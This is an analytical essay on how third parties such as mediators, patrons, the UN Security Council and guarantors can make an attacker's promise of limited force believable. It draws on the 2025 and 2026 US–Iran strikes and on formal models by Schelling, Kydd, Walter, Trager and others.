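# Third-party guarantees that a use of force will stay limited

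## What a promise of limited force is, and what a third party can add

A state that attacks another, or threatens to, often says that its aims are limited, meaning that they fall short of regime change, conquest or lasting disarmament. It may say that it wants only to set back a weapons program or push an army out of a province, and will then stop. Such a promise is called an assurance. The attacker may promise that force will stop at a stated limit, or that it will stop or never begin if the other side meets a demand. An attacker with much larger aims has every reason to say the same thing, so the state under attack (the target) often does not believe it. Third parties sometimes try to make the promise more believable. The UN Security Council may authorize force for only one purpose, an ally may refuse its bases for anything more, a neutral government may carry messages, and a patron (a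 stronger state that protects or supplies one side) may threaten to cut off its client.

On 22 June 2025, at about 2:10 a.m. in Iran, US forces struck three Iranian nuclear sites, Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel had already been attacking Iran's nuclear facilities and generals for nine days. Iran's leaders had hours to decide whether the Americans would stop after hitting the nuclear program or had begun a campaign to overthrow them. A small reply made sense if the Americans were going to stop, but if they weren't, holding back would waste the missiles Iran still had.

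They had many statements to consider, some of them conflicting. Ammon News' *US officials* relayed a CBS News report in which two senior Defense Department officials confirmed that Washington had told Tehran through diplomatic channels that it planned no further strikes and no effort at regime change. *Trump is open to regime change in Iran* (Boak and Pesoli, 2025) collected the statements that followed. On Sunday morning, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the mission "was not and has not been about regime change". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the United States had no more operations planned unless Iran attacked its interests. That afternoon, President Trump asked on social media why there wouldn't be a regime change. The previous Thursday, the White House had suggested that Trump might take two weeks to decide whether to strike at all.

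Iran chose the small reply, firing 14 missiles on Monday at Al Udeid, a US air base in Qatar. It had warned of the attack beforehand, according to CBS News' *Trump says Iran gave "early notice" about counterstrikes on U.S. base*. Iranian officials pointed out that the number of missiles matched the number of bombs the Americans had dropped and that the base was away from populated areas, Fortune (2025) reported. Five hours later Trump announced a ceasefire, which Qatar had mediated, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025). The assurance may have worked, but Iran's air defenses had offered the American bombers no resistance, and a government in that position might have kept its reply small whether or not it believed the assurance.

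### Why a threat needs an assurance

An attacker can destroy a building without anyone's cooperation. But an attacker with limited aims nearly always also wants something from the target, if only that it not hit back, and seeking that by force is coercion. In June 2025, Washington wanted Iran not to retaliate for the strikes and to return to talks about ending its nuclear work.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic statement of what coercion requires in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A threat is meant to give somebody a choice. "One more step and I shoot" can stop a man only if he also hears "And if you stop I won't". Without that assurance, he has no reason to stop, because he would be shot either way.

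How hard the assurance is to convey depends on what the threat is for. A deterrent threat is meant to keep the target from starting something, and each day that the target stays back and nobody shoots shows that the promise holds. Schelling coined the word compellence for threats meant to make the target do something. Here the attacker often has to begin hurting the target and promise to stop if it complies. In his example, the attacker promises not to shoot if the target moves back a mile, and not to then try for a second mile. Gaining the first mile doesn't show that the attacker will keep its word about the second. Schelling could think of little that would show this in advance except a long record of kept promises.

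Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) is about this neglected half of Schelling's sentence. An assurance, in Pauly's sense, is a promise that the harm depends on what the target does. It differs from the ordinary diplomatic reassurance "I mean you no harm", since the attacker does mean harm and needs the target to believe it. Pauly's example of a threat without such a promise dates from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Asked what Iran should learn from the war, a senior Bush administration official answered "Take a number", without naming anything Iran could do to avoid attack. Steps that make a threat more credible also tend to make the matching promise less credible, which Pauly calls the assurance dilemma.

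Strong states have a poor record at coercion despite their power. Pauly cites estimates that US threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro attribute much of this failure to missing assurances, and their survey experiment supports the idea that power strengthens threats while weakening promises. The success rates alone can't show whether this explanation is right, because some of the threats came with demands that no government would have met on any terms.

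### Two reasons to doubt the promise

The information problem is that a target may be unable to tell whether the attacker means its promise today. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gave the standard account of its source. War is costly, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One obstacle is that each knows more than the other about its own strength and willingness to fight, and each can gain by misstating them. Even true statements are therefore suspect. Cebul and colleagues cite Thomas Christensen's historical account of Korea in 1950. After US forces crossed the parallel into the North, Mao Zedong concluded that the Americans were bent on aggression and dismissed their later promises of restraint.

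The commitment problem is different because the attacker may mean the promise and still have reason to break it later. In Fearon's general version, two sides cannot strike a bargain that would suit them both because at least one would have an incentive to go back on it. Libya is an example well known to governments with weapons programs. In 2003 Muammar Qaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear program after American and British officials had, by Pauly's account, worked hard to convince him that they would not attack him once he disarmed. In 2011 US and British airpower helped topple him. The 2003 assurances may have been sincere, but by 2011 Libya was in civil war and the United States and Britain had new leaders.

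Pauly uses the term more narrowly, for cases where the concession itself shifts power or reputation against the target. The wider sense fits limited strikes better, because the attacker may go further for many reasons, such as an election, a new intelligence report, or an ally with bigger plans.

It is unclear whether the promise of limited force made to Iran in June 2025 was honest. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), the ambassador called this the "latest stage" of the same conflict, and cited Iran's efforts to rebuild its nuclear program behind a growing stock of missiles. If that account is right, the promise was honest but the limit was temporary, because a strike that only sets a program back leaves the attacker with the same motive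 once the program recovers. An Iranian official could just as well decide that the promise had been false from the start, and the evidence available to Tehran would not rule that out.

Schelling also saw that a sincere limit can fail during the campaign, because starting to use force disturbs the situation and tempts the attacker to "reexamine our aims and change them in mid course". The 2026 war seems to have followed this pattern closely, judging by the chronology in Michigan Public's *How Trump's Iran war objectives have shifted over time* (2026). Hegseth and Rubio kept to four military objectives, which were to prevent an Iranian nuclear weapon and to destroy the navy, the missile arsenal and the means of making more missiles. But Trump called on Iranians to take over their government, demanded "unconditional surrender" on 6 March, and a week later said it didn't matter whether Tehran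 used the word. Reopening the Strait of Hormuz was not a reason for starting the war, but it became a condition for ending it after Iran closed the strait in retaliation. If a mediator had given Tehran an accurate account of American aims on the first day, that account would have been wrong within the week.

### Four jobs for a third party

A third party's least demanding job is to carry the message, and one that does this without any power to enforce anything is an intermediary. CBS News reported that US and Qatari officials met over the weekend before the attack on Al Udeid to prepare for it. Iraq's prime minister had received a similar warning in 2020, before Iranian missiles hit a base housing American troops. None of the troops died, but doctors diagnosed more than 100 with brain injuries. An intermediary can deliver a message quickly and privately and confirm that it comes from people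 who speak for their government, but this doesn't establish that the message is true.

A third party can also witness compliance. Inspectors may check that the target has done what the attacker demanded, or observers may check that the attacker has stayed behind its line. This helps only if the attacker will act on what the witness reports. UN inspectors worked in Iraq through much of the 1990s, and Iraq had destroyed its forbidden weapons programs, though it never fully disclosed them. Pauly uses captured Iraqi recordings to show that Saddam Hussein decided no inspection report would ever lift the sanctions. He told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, so he saw no point in cooperating.

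A third party can block escalation by withholding consent only if the attacker needs something from it, such as a base, a vote, overflight rights or ammunition, and it is able to refuse. Schelling describes a case from June 1945 that shows how effective this can be. French forces had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, intending to annex it, and had announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The army depended completely on those supplies, and it withdrew. The Security Council had less leverage in 2003, when it would not endorse an invasion of Iraq and the United States invaded anyway.

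Last, a third party can promise to punish a breach after it happens. A third party that promises to punish or block violations is a guarantor. The best-known evidence for guarantors concerns civil wars. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, found that between 1940 and 1990 negotiation settled 55 percent of wars between states but only 20 percent of civil wars. She argues that civil wars are harder to settle because rebels and governments must merge their armies to make peace, and whoever disarms first is at the other's mercy. Where an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, the talks succeeded. Sudan's Anya Nya rebels, for example, put off signing the Addis Ababa agreement until Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia personally guaranteed their safety.

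This result needs some care when applied to limited strikes. Ethiopia "dwarfed" Sudan, in Walter's word, and Britain overshadowed Zimbabwe. No state overshadows the United States, Russia or China in that way, and these are among the attackers whose promises most need backing. But a target state, unlike a rebel movement, can keep its own army after a ceasefire, so a weaker guarantee may be enough.

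### Who is supposed to believe it

An attacker usually makes the same promise to three audiences that want to hear different things: the target, bystander states, and its own partners at home and abroad.

Bystanders mostly want to know whether they will be attacked next, or whether the war will wreck something they care about. Thompson, in *Coercion Through IOs*, argues that powerful states go to the Security Council to reassure them. By accepting the delays and constraints of a mandate, which authorizes force for stated purposes and within stated limits, a powerful state shows other leaders that its ambitions are limited. The Council's approval also gives foreign publics a shortcut for judging whether the action is justified. Thompson says explicitly that these leaders are those of nontarget states. Convincing them that the attacker is after only one government does not reassure that government.

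The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2025), sent to the Council five days after the strikes on Iran, described the action as "directed solely against the Iranian nuclear programme" and reserved the right to act again against future attacks or threats of attack. A diplomat from a distant country could read that reservation as boilerplate, but in Tehran it would look more like a list of grounds for the next strike.

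The attacker's partners may want the opposite assurance, that it will not stop too soon. A partner who wants more than the promised limit and can act alone is a spoiler. Pauly recounts an example from the surrender of Fort William Henry in 1757. A French general agreed to let the British garrison of 2,300 march out, but his Native allies, who had come hundreds of miles for plunder and felt cheated of it by the terms, attacked the column and caused dozens of casualties. The French had made the promise sincerely but could not keep it. In June 2025 the obvious potential spoiler was Israel. Trump had opposed an Israeli plan to kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to the officials in Ammon News' report. The opening strikes of February 2026 killed Khamenei.

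Sometimes a promise made to one audience reaches another. Manes (2025), in *White House Releases Letter Notifying Congress of Iran Strikes*, reports that the president told Congress the June strikes were "limited in scope and purpose". Iran could read that too, and might reasonably have given it more weight than a private message, because misleading Congress can have consequences for a president at home. Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis thought that adversaries learn most from what they overhear. The letter's value is doubtful, though, because the president had mused publicly about regime change the day before the White House released it.

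### Three questions to ask of any third party

What a third party can add depends on whether it knows the attacker's plans, whether it can make exceeding the limit worse for the attacker, and whether it will still want to do so later. The first matters for the information problem, since a third party that is guessing about the attacker's intentions can add nothing to the target's own guess. The other two matter for the commitment problem, where the attacker's current intentions don't matter.

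The questions about cost and will are based on Walter's conditions for a credible guarantor. Walter says the guarantor needs an interest of its own in upholding the promise, enough force and willingness to punish whoever breaks it, and a way to signal its resolve, such as stationing troops in the path of an attack. For limited strikes, force is too narrow a standard. Truman moved the French using only his control of supplies, and an ally that closes its airfields may do more than one that sends a brigade. Walter also warns that a guarantee cannot end a war that the combatants want to continue. Similarly, a third party can make an honest limit believable far more easily than it can impose one on an attacker that wants to go on. Imposing a limit requires the kind of leverage Truman had over de Gaulle's army.

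The question about what happens later is the easiest of the three to forget while a deal is being made. In August 2023 the United States and Iran agreed on the release of five American detainees in exchange for access to $6 billion of frozen Iranian oil revenue. Qatar was to oversee the money's release. It knew the exact terms and held the funds in its own banks. The detainees went home in September. Iran had not yet drawn any of the money when Hamas, the Palestinian group it supports, attacked Israel and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again.

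## Theory: when a third party's word carries information

In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig tried to persuade the Argentine generals to withdraw. He sent an envoy to tell their leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that the British would fight for the islands and that the United States would support them. By Haig's account, Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, and Haig knew the British well enough to give it. But he sympathized with them and wanted the Argentines out, so he would have had reason to give the same warning even if he had thought the British were bluffing.

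*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) opens with this failure and builds a formal model of the problem. A mediator's advice is cheap talk, meaning that the mediator gives up nothing by offering it and it affects the outcome only by changing what the listener believes. The listener therefore has to ask what the mediator would have said if the truth had been different. Haig failed this test because he was on the other side, but Kydd finds, more surprisingly, that a mediator who takes no side and wants only peace also fails it.

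### Why a peacemaker's word can be worthless

In the model, two states are dividing something of value, such as a territory. The first would rather keep its present share than fight. The second might fight for more, depending on how much a war would cost it, and the first state doesn't know that cost. A large concession would satisfy most of the opponents the first state might face, but if the opponent is bluffing, the first state gives up territory unnecessarily. Before deciding how much to concede, it hears from a mediator who has imperfect information about whether the opponent will fight.

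Suppose the mediator's information suggests that the opponent is bluffing. If the mediator says so, the first state will concede less, and since the information may be wrong, war becomes more likely. If the mediator claims that the opponent will fight, the first state will concede more and war becomes less likely. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war therefore has what Kydd calls an "insuperable incentive to lie", and will always say that the opponent will fight. The first state can work this out, so it ignores the mediator even when the warning is true.

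The numbers in Kydd's diagrams illustrate how strong the temptation to lie is. The first state holds 60 percent of the prize but has only a 40 percent chance of winning a war. The opponent is as likely to be bluffing as not, and the mediator's information is wrong 40 percent of the time. If war breaks out, the first state and the mediator each lose the equivalent of 30 percent of the prize's value. With these values, a trusted mediator who suspects a bluff creates a 20 percent chance of war by saying so and about a 3 percent chance by lying.

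A stake in the result can outweigh that difference. A mediator who wants the first state to keep its territory dislikes needless concessions and will accept some risk of war to prevent them. With the same numbers, the stake is large enough only if the mediator cares about the first state's share at least 78 percent as much as that state does. A mediator above about 138 percent is a zealot, who would urge the state to stand firm even against an opponent that would probably fight. Both limits fall if the mediator minds war less.

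So a side should believe a mediator that is its friend, because a friend would have said "stand firm" if it had thought that was safe. Kydd's example is Viktor Chernomyrdin, the Russian envoy to Belgrade during NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999. Russian officials told Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd acknowledges that the case is disputed, because the political scientist Andrew Stigler argues that Russia no longer sided with Milošević by then and that the invasion threat mattered little.

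### From resolve to limited aims

Kydd's mediator reports on whether an opponent will fight, while the target of a limited strike wants to know whether the attacker will stop. In both cases, a mediator who wants only to prevent a wider war has an incentive to send the calming message, whether that is "they will fight, so give way" or "they will stop, so hold your fire". Such a mediator would call any attack limited to discourage retaliation. A friend of the target would be more careful, because if the attack were really the start of a campaign to overthrow the government, a target that held back could lose its missiles on the ground, and the friend would lose an ally.

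The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Bombs have just hit a state's weapons program. Its leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that the attack is limited, and they will retaliate unless their estimate rises above 60 percent. One messenger says "limited" after every attack. Another, a friend of the target, has good sources in the attacker's capital and reports honestly. The friend is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not the attack is limited.

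| What the target hears | Chance that the attack is limited | What the target does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | Fires back |
| "Limited", from the messenger who always says so | 50% | Fires back |
| "Limited", from the friend | 90% | Holds fire |
| "Not limited", from the friend | 10% | Fires back |

Out of 100 such attacks, 50 would be limited. The friend would recognize 45 of these and mistake 5 of the others for limited ones, so 45 of its 50 calming reports would be true. Without the friend, the target would retaliate all 100 times, including 50 times against an attacker that was about to stop. With the friend, it would make that mistake only 5 times, but it would also hold its fire 5 times at the start of a larger war.

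The friend doesn't have to be perfectly honest. If it said "limited" in half of the cases where it believed otherwise, its word would still raise the target's belief to 63 percent, just enough to keep it from firing. If it did so in two-thirds of those cases, the target's belief would reach only 58 percent and it would fire. A low starting belief is also hard to overcome. If the target started at 10 percent, perhaps because the same attacker had broken an earlier promise, hearing "limited" from a fully honest friend would raise its belief to only 50 percent.

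The 90 percent figure is generous, because good mediators of this kind are rare. Kydd points out that the mediator has to favor the listener but know a lot about the other side, and the contacts that provide this knowledge tend to create sympathy for that side. Haig could judge British intentions because of his long association with British officials, which was also why the Argentines had no use for him. Similarly, a government that knows an attacker's war plans is more often the attacker's ally than the target's.

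### When both sides need reassurance

Kydd's later work seems to reverse his finding on bias. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) concludes that a mediator can't build trust between two sides if it is biased toward one of them or only wants them to cooperate. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005), an earlier draft of that article, gives the argument in detail. Two sides each decide whether to cooperate, for instance by keeping to a peace deal, and each fears that the other will cheat. The mediator knows something about how trustworthy each side is and advises them separately.

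A mediator who only wants a deal will vouch for both sides whatever it knows. A biased mediator will vouch for its favorite, because it wouldn't mind if the favorite cheated. Both sides can believe a mediator only if it would rather have no deal than see either side cheat the other. Kydd argues that a mediator will have this preference if it really wants a compromise, which cheating would put at risk, and doesn't dislike war too strongly. His argument also settles an apparent disagreement with Robert Rauchhaus, whose similar model found that neutral mediators can be credible. Rauchhaus's neutral mediator prefers an outcome somewhere in the middle, whereas the unbiased mediator in Kydd's 2003 model doesn't care about the terms.

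The two Kydd models are compatible because the 2003 mediator has to convince only one listener. Kydd notes that a mediator biased toward one side can still tell that side the truth about its opponent, since it doesn't want its favorite to be cheated. But it can't vouch for its favorite to the opponent. A friend of the target can therefore tell it that the strikes will stop, which may be enough if the attacker means to stop anyway. If the attacker will stop only once it trusts the target not to rebuild, someone else has to provide that assurance.

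These results assume that mediators don't value honesty for its own sake. A mediator who expects to work again may still be honest out of self-interest. In a repeated version of the model, nobody rehires a mediator who vouched for a party that then cheated, and fear of this can keep a mediator honest despite a limited amount of bias. Kydd suggests that the Scandinavian countries, which specialize in mediation, could have such a reputation to protect. President Clinton had less reason to worry about future mediation work when he mediated between Israelis and Palestinians at Camp David in 2000, because he was unlikely to get another opportunity that large. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues build on the 2003 model in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* and argue that deception is riskier for democratic mediators because their media are more likely to uncover it.

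Reputation should be a good check on mediators who relay promises of limited force, since everyone soon finds out whether the bombing stopped. But a mediator that relayed a sincere promise also loses reputation if the attacker later expands its aims. In the repeated model, a mediator never loses its job for warning that a party is untrustworthy, so a cautious mediator may stop vouching for attackers altogether.

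### Messengers who know only what the two sides tell them

Kydd's mediator has some information of its own, perhaps from spies or from long contact with the parties. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, ask what a mediator can achieve if everything it knows comes from the two sides. In their example, one state makes a final offer to another, whose cost of war is equally likely to be a tenth or half of the prize's value. A generous offer would satisfy either kind of opponent. A stingy offer would satisfy only an opponent with high costs, but it leaves the first state better off on average, so the first state makes it and accepts a 50 percent chance of war. An opponent with low costs would like to announce that it will fight, but the announcement would carry no information, because an opponent with high costs would say the same thing to get the generous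 offer.

When the uncertainty is about the parties' own costs or resolve, talking through a mediator can lead only to outcomes they could also reach by talking directly. If the mediator would pass on what it hears, and the first state would believe it, the high-cost opponent lies to the mediator just as it would have lied directly. If the mediator wouldn't pass the information on, or couldn't do so credibly, the opponent can safely tell it the truth, but the first state learns nothing. Fey and Ramsay prove this result for a mediator with any bias or none, and for any bargaining procedure that leaves each side free to fight instead of settling.

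An attacker's aims create the same problem, although their theorem doesn't cover aims. An attacker with larger aims would lie to a mediator just as it would to the target, so the target would learn no more from a mediator who faithfully relayed the attacker's assurances than from the attacker's public statements. A messenger may still be valuable when the two governments have no other way to talk, because the theorem compares mediation with direct talk rather than with no communication at all.

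Mediators with their own sources of information can do more. Fey and Ramsay cite the American envoy Robert Gates, who in 1990 took US intelligence and the results of war games to India and Pakistan to show that neither would gain from a war. They doubt that an outsider can learn much about a leader's resolve or preferences unless the leader chooses to reveal them. An attacker's intention to stop is mostly private in the same way. But some aims require visible preparations, so a government with satellites could see that no invasion force was assembling and tell the target. It could say less about the limits of an air campaign, because the same aircraft can bomb a factory one night and a ministry the next.

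### What Security Council approval tells other states

A group of states that usually disagree may be more informative than a single mediator. Thompson takes this idea from research on committees in the US Congress. The rest of Congress learns more when a bill is approved by a committee with members on both sides of the issue than by one whose members all think alike, because the like-minded committee would have approved almost any bill of that kind. The Security Council has fifteen members from different regions, and a resolution authorizing force needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. A "coalition of the willing" consists of states that already agree with the attacker, so its support gives other governments little reason to feel safer.

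An attacker that seeks a mandate has to accept delay, present goals that others can accept, bargain with the members, and then act while governments that don't share its interests watch. Thompson thinks a more ambitious state would refuse these conditions, and tests the argument on the Gulf War of 1991.

Because the signal is aimed mainly at bystanders, these costs wouldn't necessarily screen out an attacker that wanted to overthrow a single unpopular government and then withdraw, since most Council members might not object to that. By Kydd's logic, the target could learn more from how its own friends vote. A permanent member that wanted the target's government to survive might negotiate the limits of a resolution and then let it pass, which would be better evidence than the votes of states with no such wish. Even then, the target would have to consider whether its friend had traded the vote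 for something else.

Thompson also says that international institutions typically can't solve the commitment problem for powerful states. They make the consequences of abandoning an agreed course worse, but a powerful state can often bear them, as the United States did over Iraq in 2003. He considers commitment less important for his own question, which is about a single episode of coercion. A target can't dismiss the problem as easily, because it has to live with whatever the attacker decides after the vote.

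Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize*, explains the Council's influence differently. He observes that, at least since the Gulf War, states have behaved as if failing to win its approval would hurt them, and he doubts that law or morality explains this. In his account, governments and citizens look to the Council for political reassurance about a war's consequences. Approval is a kind of pact among the great powers, in which those that could make trouble for the attacker accept its planned action. The Council's decisions also give other states a shared standard for judging when an attacker has gone too far, which makes it easier for them to resist together.

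Voeten's explanation gives a target somewhat more reason for hope than Thompson's does, because an attacker that exceeds its mandate has broken a bargain with states that may be able to punish it. But the great powers make such bargains for their own benefit, and the target gains only if one of them minds the breach enough to act.

### A patron's promise to fight

Kydd's peace-only mediator can't convey a calming message because it would say calming things whether or not they were true. Trager (2015), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, studies a message that makes war more likely, a third party's promise to fight beside a weaker state, its protégé. The promise is only words, and the third party can make it in private, yet the protégé's adversary can learn from it. A protégé that expects help will demand more and be slower to back down. A third party that didn't intend to fight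 wouldn't want to encourage this, because the protégé might end up in a disastrous war alone. In one of Trager's examples, a US promise to support full independence for Taiwan might lead Taiwan to take steps that provoked a Chinese attack. The United States would then have to fight or watch Taiwan's destruction. Chinese officials would therefore be right to take even a secret promise seriously.

A patron's promise carries information only under narrow conditions. The patron must prefer the existing situation to a war that the protégé fights alone. Trager thinks this was true of Britain and France in 1938, which would not have wanted Czechoslovakia to fight Germany without them. It would be less true of Britain if Belgium faced an invasion, because Britain might want the Belgians to resist even without help, to keep the invader away from British shores. Britain would then have a reason to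 promise help it didn't mean to send. The patron must also be strong enough to embolden the protégé, but not so strong that the adversary is certain to give in, because a false promise would then carry no risk.

The adversary's willingness to fight must also be in doubt. In the numerical example behind one of Trager's diagrams, if the protégé has a 20 percent chance of winning alone, the promise is informative only when the chance of facing a highly resolved adversary is between about 38 and 67 percent. Below that range the patron is too tempted to bluff, and above it even a patron that would fight prefers not to encourage its protégé.

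A target's patron might try to enforce a limit on strikes by promising to fight only if the target holds back and the attacker goes too far anyway. In Trager's model, no patron can make believable a similar promise to defend a protégé only if the protégé leaves the status quo alone and the adversary attacks it. This result assumes that wars end in complete victory or complete defeat. A strike that sets back a weapons program and then stops produces neither, so the patron's promise may be easier to believe in practice.

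The protégé can also be the attacker. In 2015, Trager used the example of American support for Israel against Iran, which was credible partly because it emboldened Israel and might have brought war closer. But if Iran believed an American assurance that Israel would stop after a few strikes, war would become less likely, and in Trager's model a statement with that effect conveys no information. Iran would therefore have more reason to believe American threats on Israel's behalf than American promises of Israeli restraint, unless it could see the United States doing something to hold Israel back.

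## Theory: when a third party can hold the attacker back

An attacker may honestly plan to stop and later change its mind, and a third party cannot report that decision before it is made. A third party that wants the limit to hold therefore has to change what the attacker would gain or lose by breaking it.

### The restraint condition

An attacker will keep to its limit if G < p × L, where G is its gain from going further, p is the chance that a guarantor acts, and L is the loss the guarantor can impose. Walter similarly describes a guarantor's job as making sure that a party no longer gains more by cheating on an agreement than by keeping it.

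The numbers below are hypothetical. One guarantor is a neutral state that will probably respond to a breach by cutting some trade, which would hurt the attacker only a little. The other is the attacker's patron, which could cut off the attacker's ammunition and loans but would rather avoid a quarrel.

| | Neutral state | Strong patron |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it acts | 80% | 40% |
| Cost it can impose | 10 | 100 |
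| Expected cost of going further | 8 | 40 |
| Attacker would gain 5 | Attacker stops | Attacker stops |
| Attacker would gain 20 | Attacker goes further | Attacker stops |
| Attacker would gain 60 | Attacker goes further | Attacker goes further |

The neutral state is twice as likely to act, but the patron can hold the attacker back from a gain five times as large.

The same attacker could face all three gains in one war. Before the first strike, a longer campaign looks difficult, and the net gain from it is only 5. Once the attacker has destroyed the target's air defenses, continuing is easier and the gain rises to 20. If the target's government then starts to lose control of its capital, overthrowing it looks possible and the gain rises to 60. The patron is as willing to act as it was at the start, but its guarantee no longer works. To restore it, the patron would have to convince the attacker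 that the chance of a cutoff was above 60 percent. A guarantee that is only just strong enough to hold the attacker back at the start is therefore likely to fail if the campaign goes well.

The gain may also have little to do with the target. In 1975, Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez*, and Henry Kissinger pressed for air strikes even after the crew was released. Pauly recounts that he wanted to discourage others from taking hostages.

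A guarantee restrains the attacker only if the attacker thinks the guarantor is likely enough to punish a breach. If the guarantor secretly promises the target that it will punish one, the attacker has no reason to behave differently. If the attacker knows of the promise but thinks the guarantor is bluffing, it will go ahead, even if the promise is sincere. The target therefore has to judge both the guarantor and the attacker's opinion of the guarantor.

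The target also has to guess how much the attacker would gain. If it thinks any value from 0 to 100 is equally likely, it would expect the limit to hold 40 percent of the time with the patron's backing and only 8 percent with the neutral state's. Pauly describes giving in to a threat as a gamble, and argues that targets accept worse odds as the punishment for defiance becomes more severe. At 40 percent, a government that expects to be destroyed if it retaliates might accept those odds and not retaliate, while one that could fight to a draw probably wouldn't.

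A third party can also reduce the attacker's gain. If the attacker needs a neighbor's airfields for a longer campaign, closing them might cut its gain from 60 to 5, and then even the neutral state's small penalty would be enough to hold it back. Truman's cutoff of supplies to the French army in 1945 worked partly this way, since the army couldn't have stayed in the Aosta Valley for long without them.

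### Why fighters who disarm need an enforcer

Walter's theory explains why governments and rebels often keep fighting even after they have agreed on how to share power. After a war between states, both sides keep their armies, and they can watch each other, create buffer zones, find allies and cut off trade if the other side cheats. A state with strong defenses may be no worse off after a surprise attack than it was before the settlement, and it may have used the pause to restock. It can therefore take a chance on a doubtful promise.

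Walter argues that in a civil war, where the two sides must merge their armies, disarming gradually and in matching steps only postpones the problem. At some point one side will no longer be able to defend itself, and its opponent only has to wait until then. Since both sides can see this coming, they stop complying earlier or never sign an agreement. Even a plan that was 95 percent safe might not persuade them, because the other 5 percent could mean annihilation. New courts and police forces can't reassure them either, since officials from the two warring sides would run these institutions.

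The war in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, shows that control of the army can matter far more than the political terms. Robert Mugabe, a leader of the Black guerrillas, said in 1977 that he would rather have the guerrillas control the army and the white prime minister, Ian Smith, hold every seat in parliament than the reverse. In 1979 the guerrillas signed a settlement only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops and keep them there until a new government was in place. Many of the camps where the guerrillas gathered were near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia, so that they could escape if attacked.

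The restraint condition should also include the target's own strength. Suppose the target's missiles could inflict an expected loss of 30 on an attacker that went further. Together with the patron's 40, this makes 70, enough to stop an attacker that would gain 60. If the target loses its missiles, only the patron's 40 is left, and the attacker goes further.

A limited campaign can destroy the target's means of punishing a broken promise, even if the attacker means to stop. Attackers often begin with air defenses and missile launchers because these threaten their aircraft and bases, but the target would also use these weapons to retaliate if the attacker kept going. After a few days of bombing, a state may be nearly as exposed as Walter's disarmed rebels. Walter found that former enemies felt safer when each kept weapons that the other could see. An attacker that wanted the target to believe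 the campaign would stay limited might therefore leave some of the target's missiles alone, but its pilots and commanders would have good reason to object.

### When the attacker is a great power

A guarantor will punish a breach only if it cares about the limit more than it fears the attacker's response, and a great power's response can be very dangerous. The most severe punishments are therefore often the least likely. War might do a nuclear-armed attacker 1,000 units of harm, but if the chance of the guarantor going to war is 1 percent, the expected harm is only 10. An embargo that would do 30 units of harm and has a 70 percent chance of happening restrains the attacker more, because its expected harm is 21.

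The same problem arises in the debate over protecting Ukraine after a ceasefire with Russia. One proposal is a US commitment modeled on Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. RAND's *In Ukraine, Is the U.S. Promising Too Much?* (2025) argues that such a promise would not be credible. Presidents Obama, Biden and Trump all declined to send troops to defend Ukraine, which suggests that none of them thought US interests there were worth a war with Russia. Supporters of the proposal reply that US forces stayed home because there was no treaty. A treaty would make staying out more embarrassing, so the past refusals don't settle the matter, but they are strong evidence of how much the US cares. *Ukraine's Security Guarantees* (2026), from the Ukrainian think tank Razumkov Centre, likewise finds no potential guarantor willing to fight Russia directly.

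Another great power may be better placed to restrain the attacker. Pauly suggests that promises are easier to believe between equals, since each can punish the other for breaking its word, and that they may be hardest to believe when one state is so strong that no rival can restrain it. But a rival strong enough to enforce the limit could also turn a short air campaign into a war between great powers. The rival would know this when deciding whether to act, and so would the attacker.

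A powerful state that can't find a guarantor may still have a reputation to lose. Cebul and colleagues argue that a state known for keeping its promises has a reason to keep the next one, because it will want other governments to believe it in future disputes. Their example is the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who took no Austrian territory after defeating Austria and then built a network of treaties, which calmed Germany's neighbors for a time, though his successors eventually undid his work. In the restraint condition, losing such a reputation is one more thing the attacker risks by going further. That risk may not deter an attacker that sees a single chance to remove an enemy for good.

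### Partners and spoilers

Pauly's assurance dilemma comes partly from power, since little stops a strong attacker from attacking after the target has complied. It can also arise suddenly, when an attacker prepares to carry out its threat and loses control over whether the attack goes ahead. In 1940, a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam and ordered preparations for the raid to make the threat more credible. When Rotterdam agreed to surrender, his order to hold off reached the air base late, and the bombers dropped 60 tons of explosives on the city.

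Recruiting allies can have a similar effect. Pauly places the members of a coalition on a line from 0 to 1, where 1 is the settlement the target would like best. Suppose the attacker would accept a settlement at 0.5. Pauly calls an ally that would accept 0.7 a partner. It wants less from the target than the attacker does, so it will go along if the attacker stops. An ally that insists on 0.2 is a potential spoiler, because a settlement that satisfies the attacker will leave it dissatisfied. A spoiler with its own aircraft can do much more damage to the promise than one that can only object.

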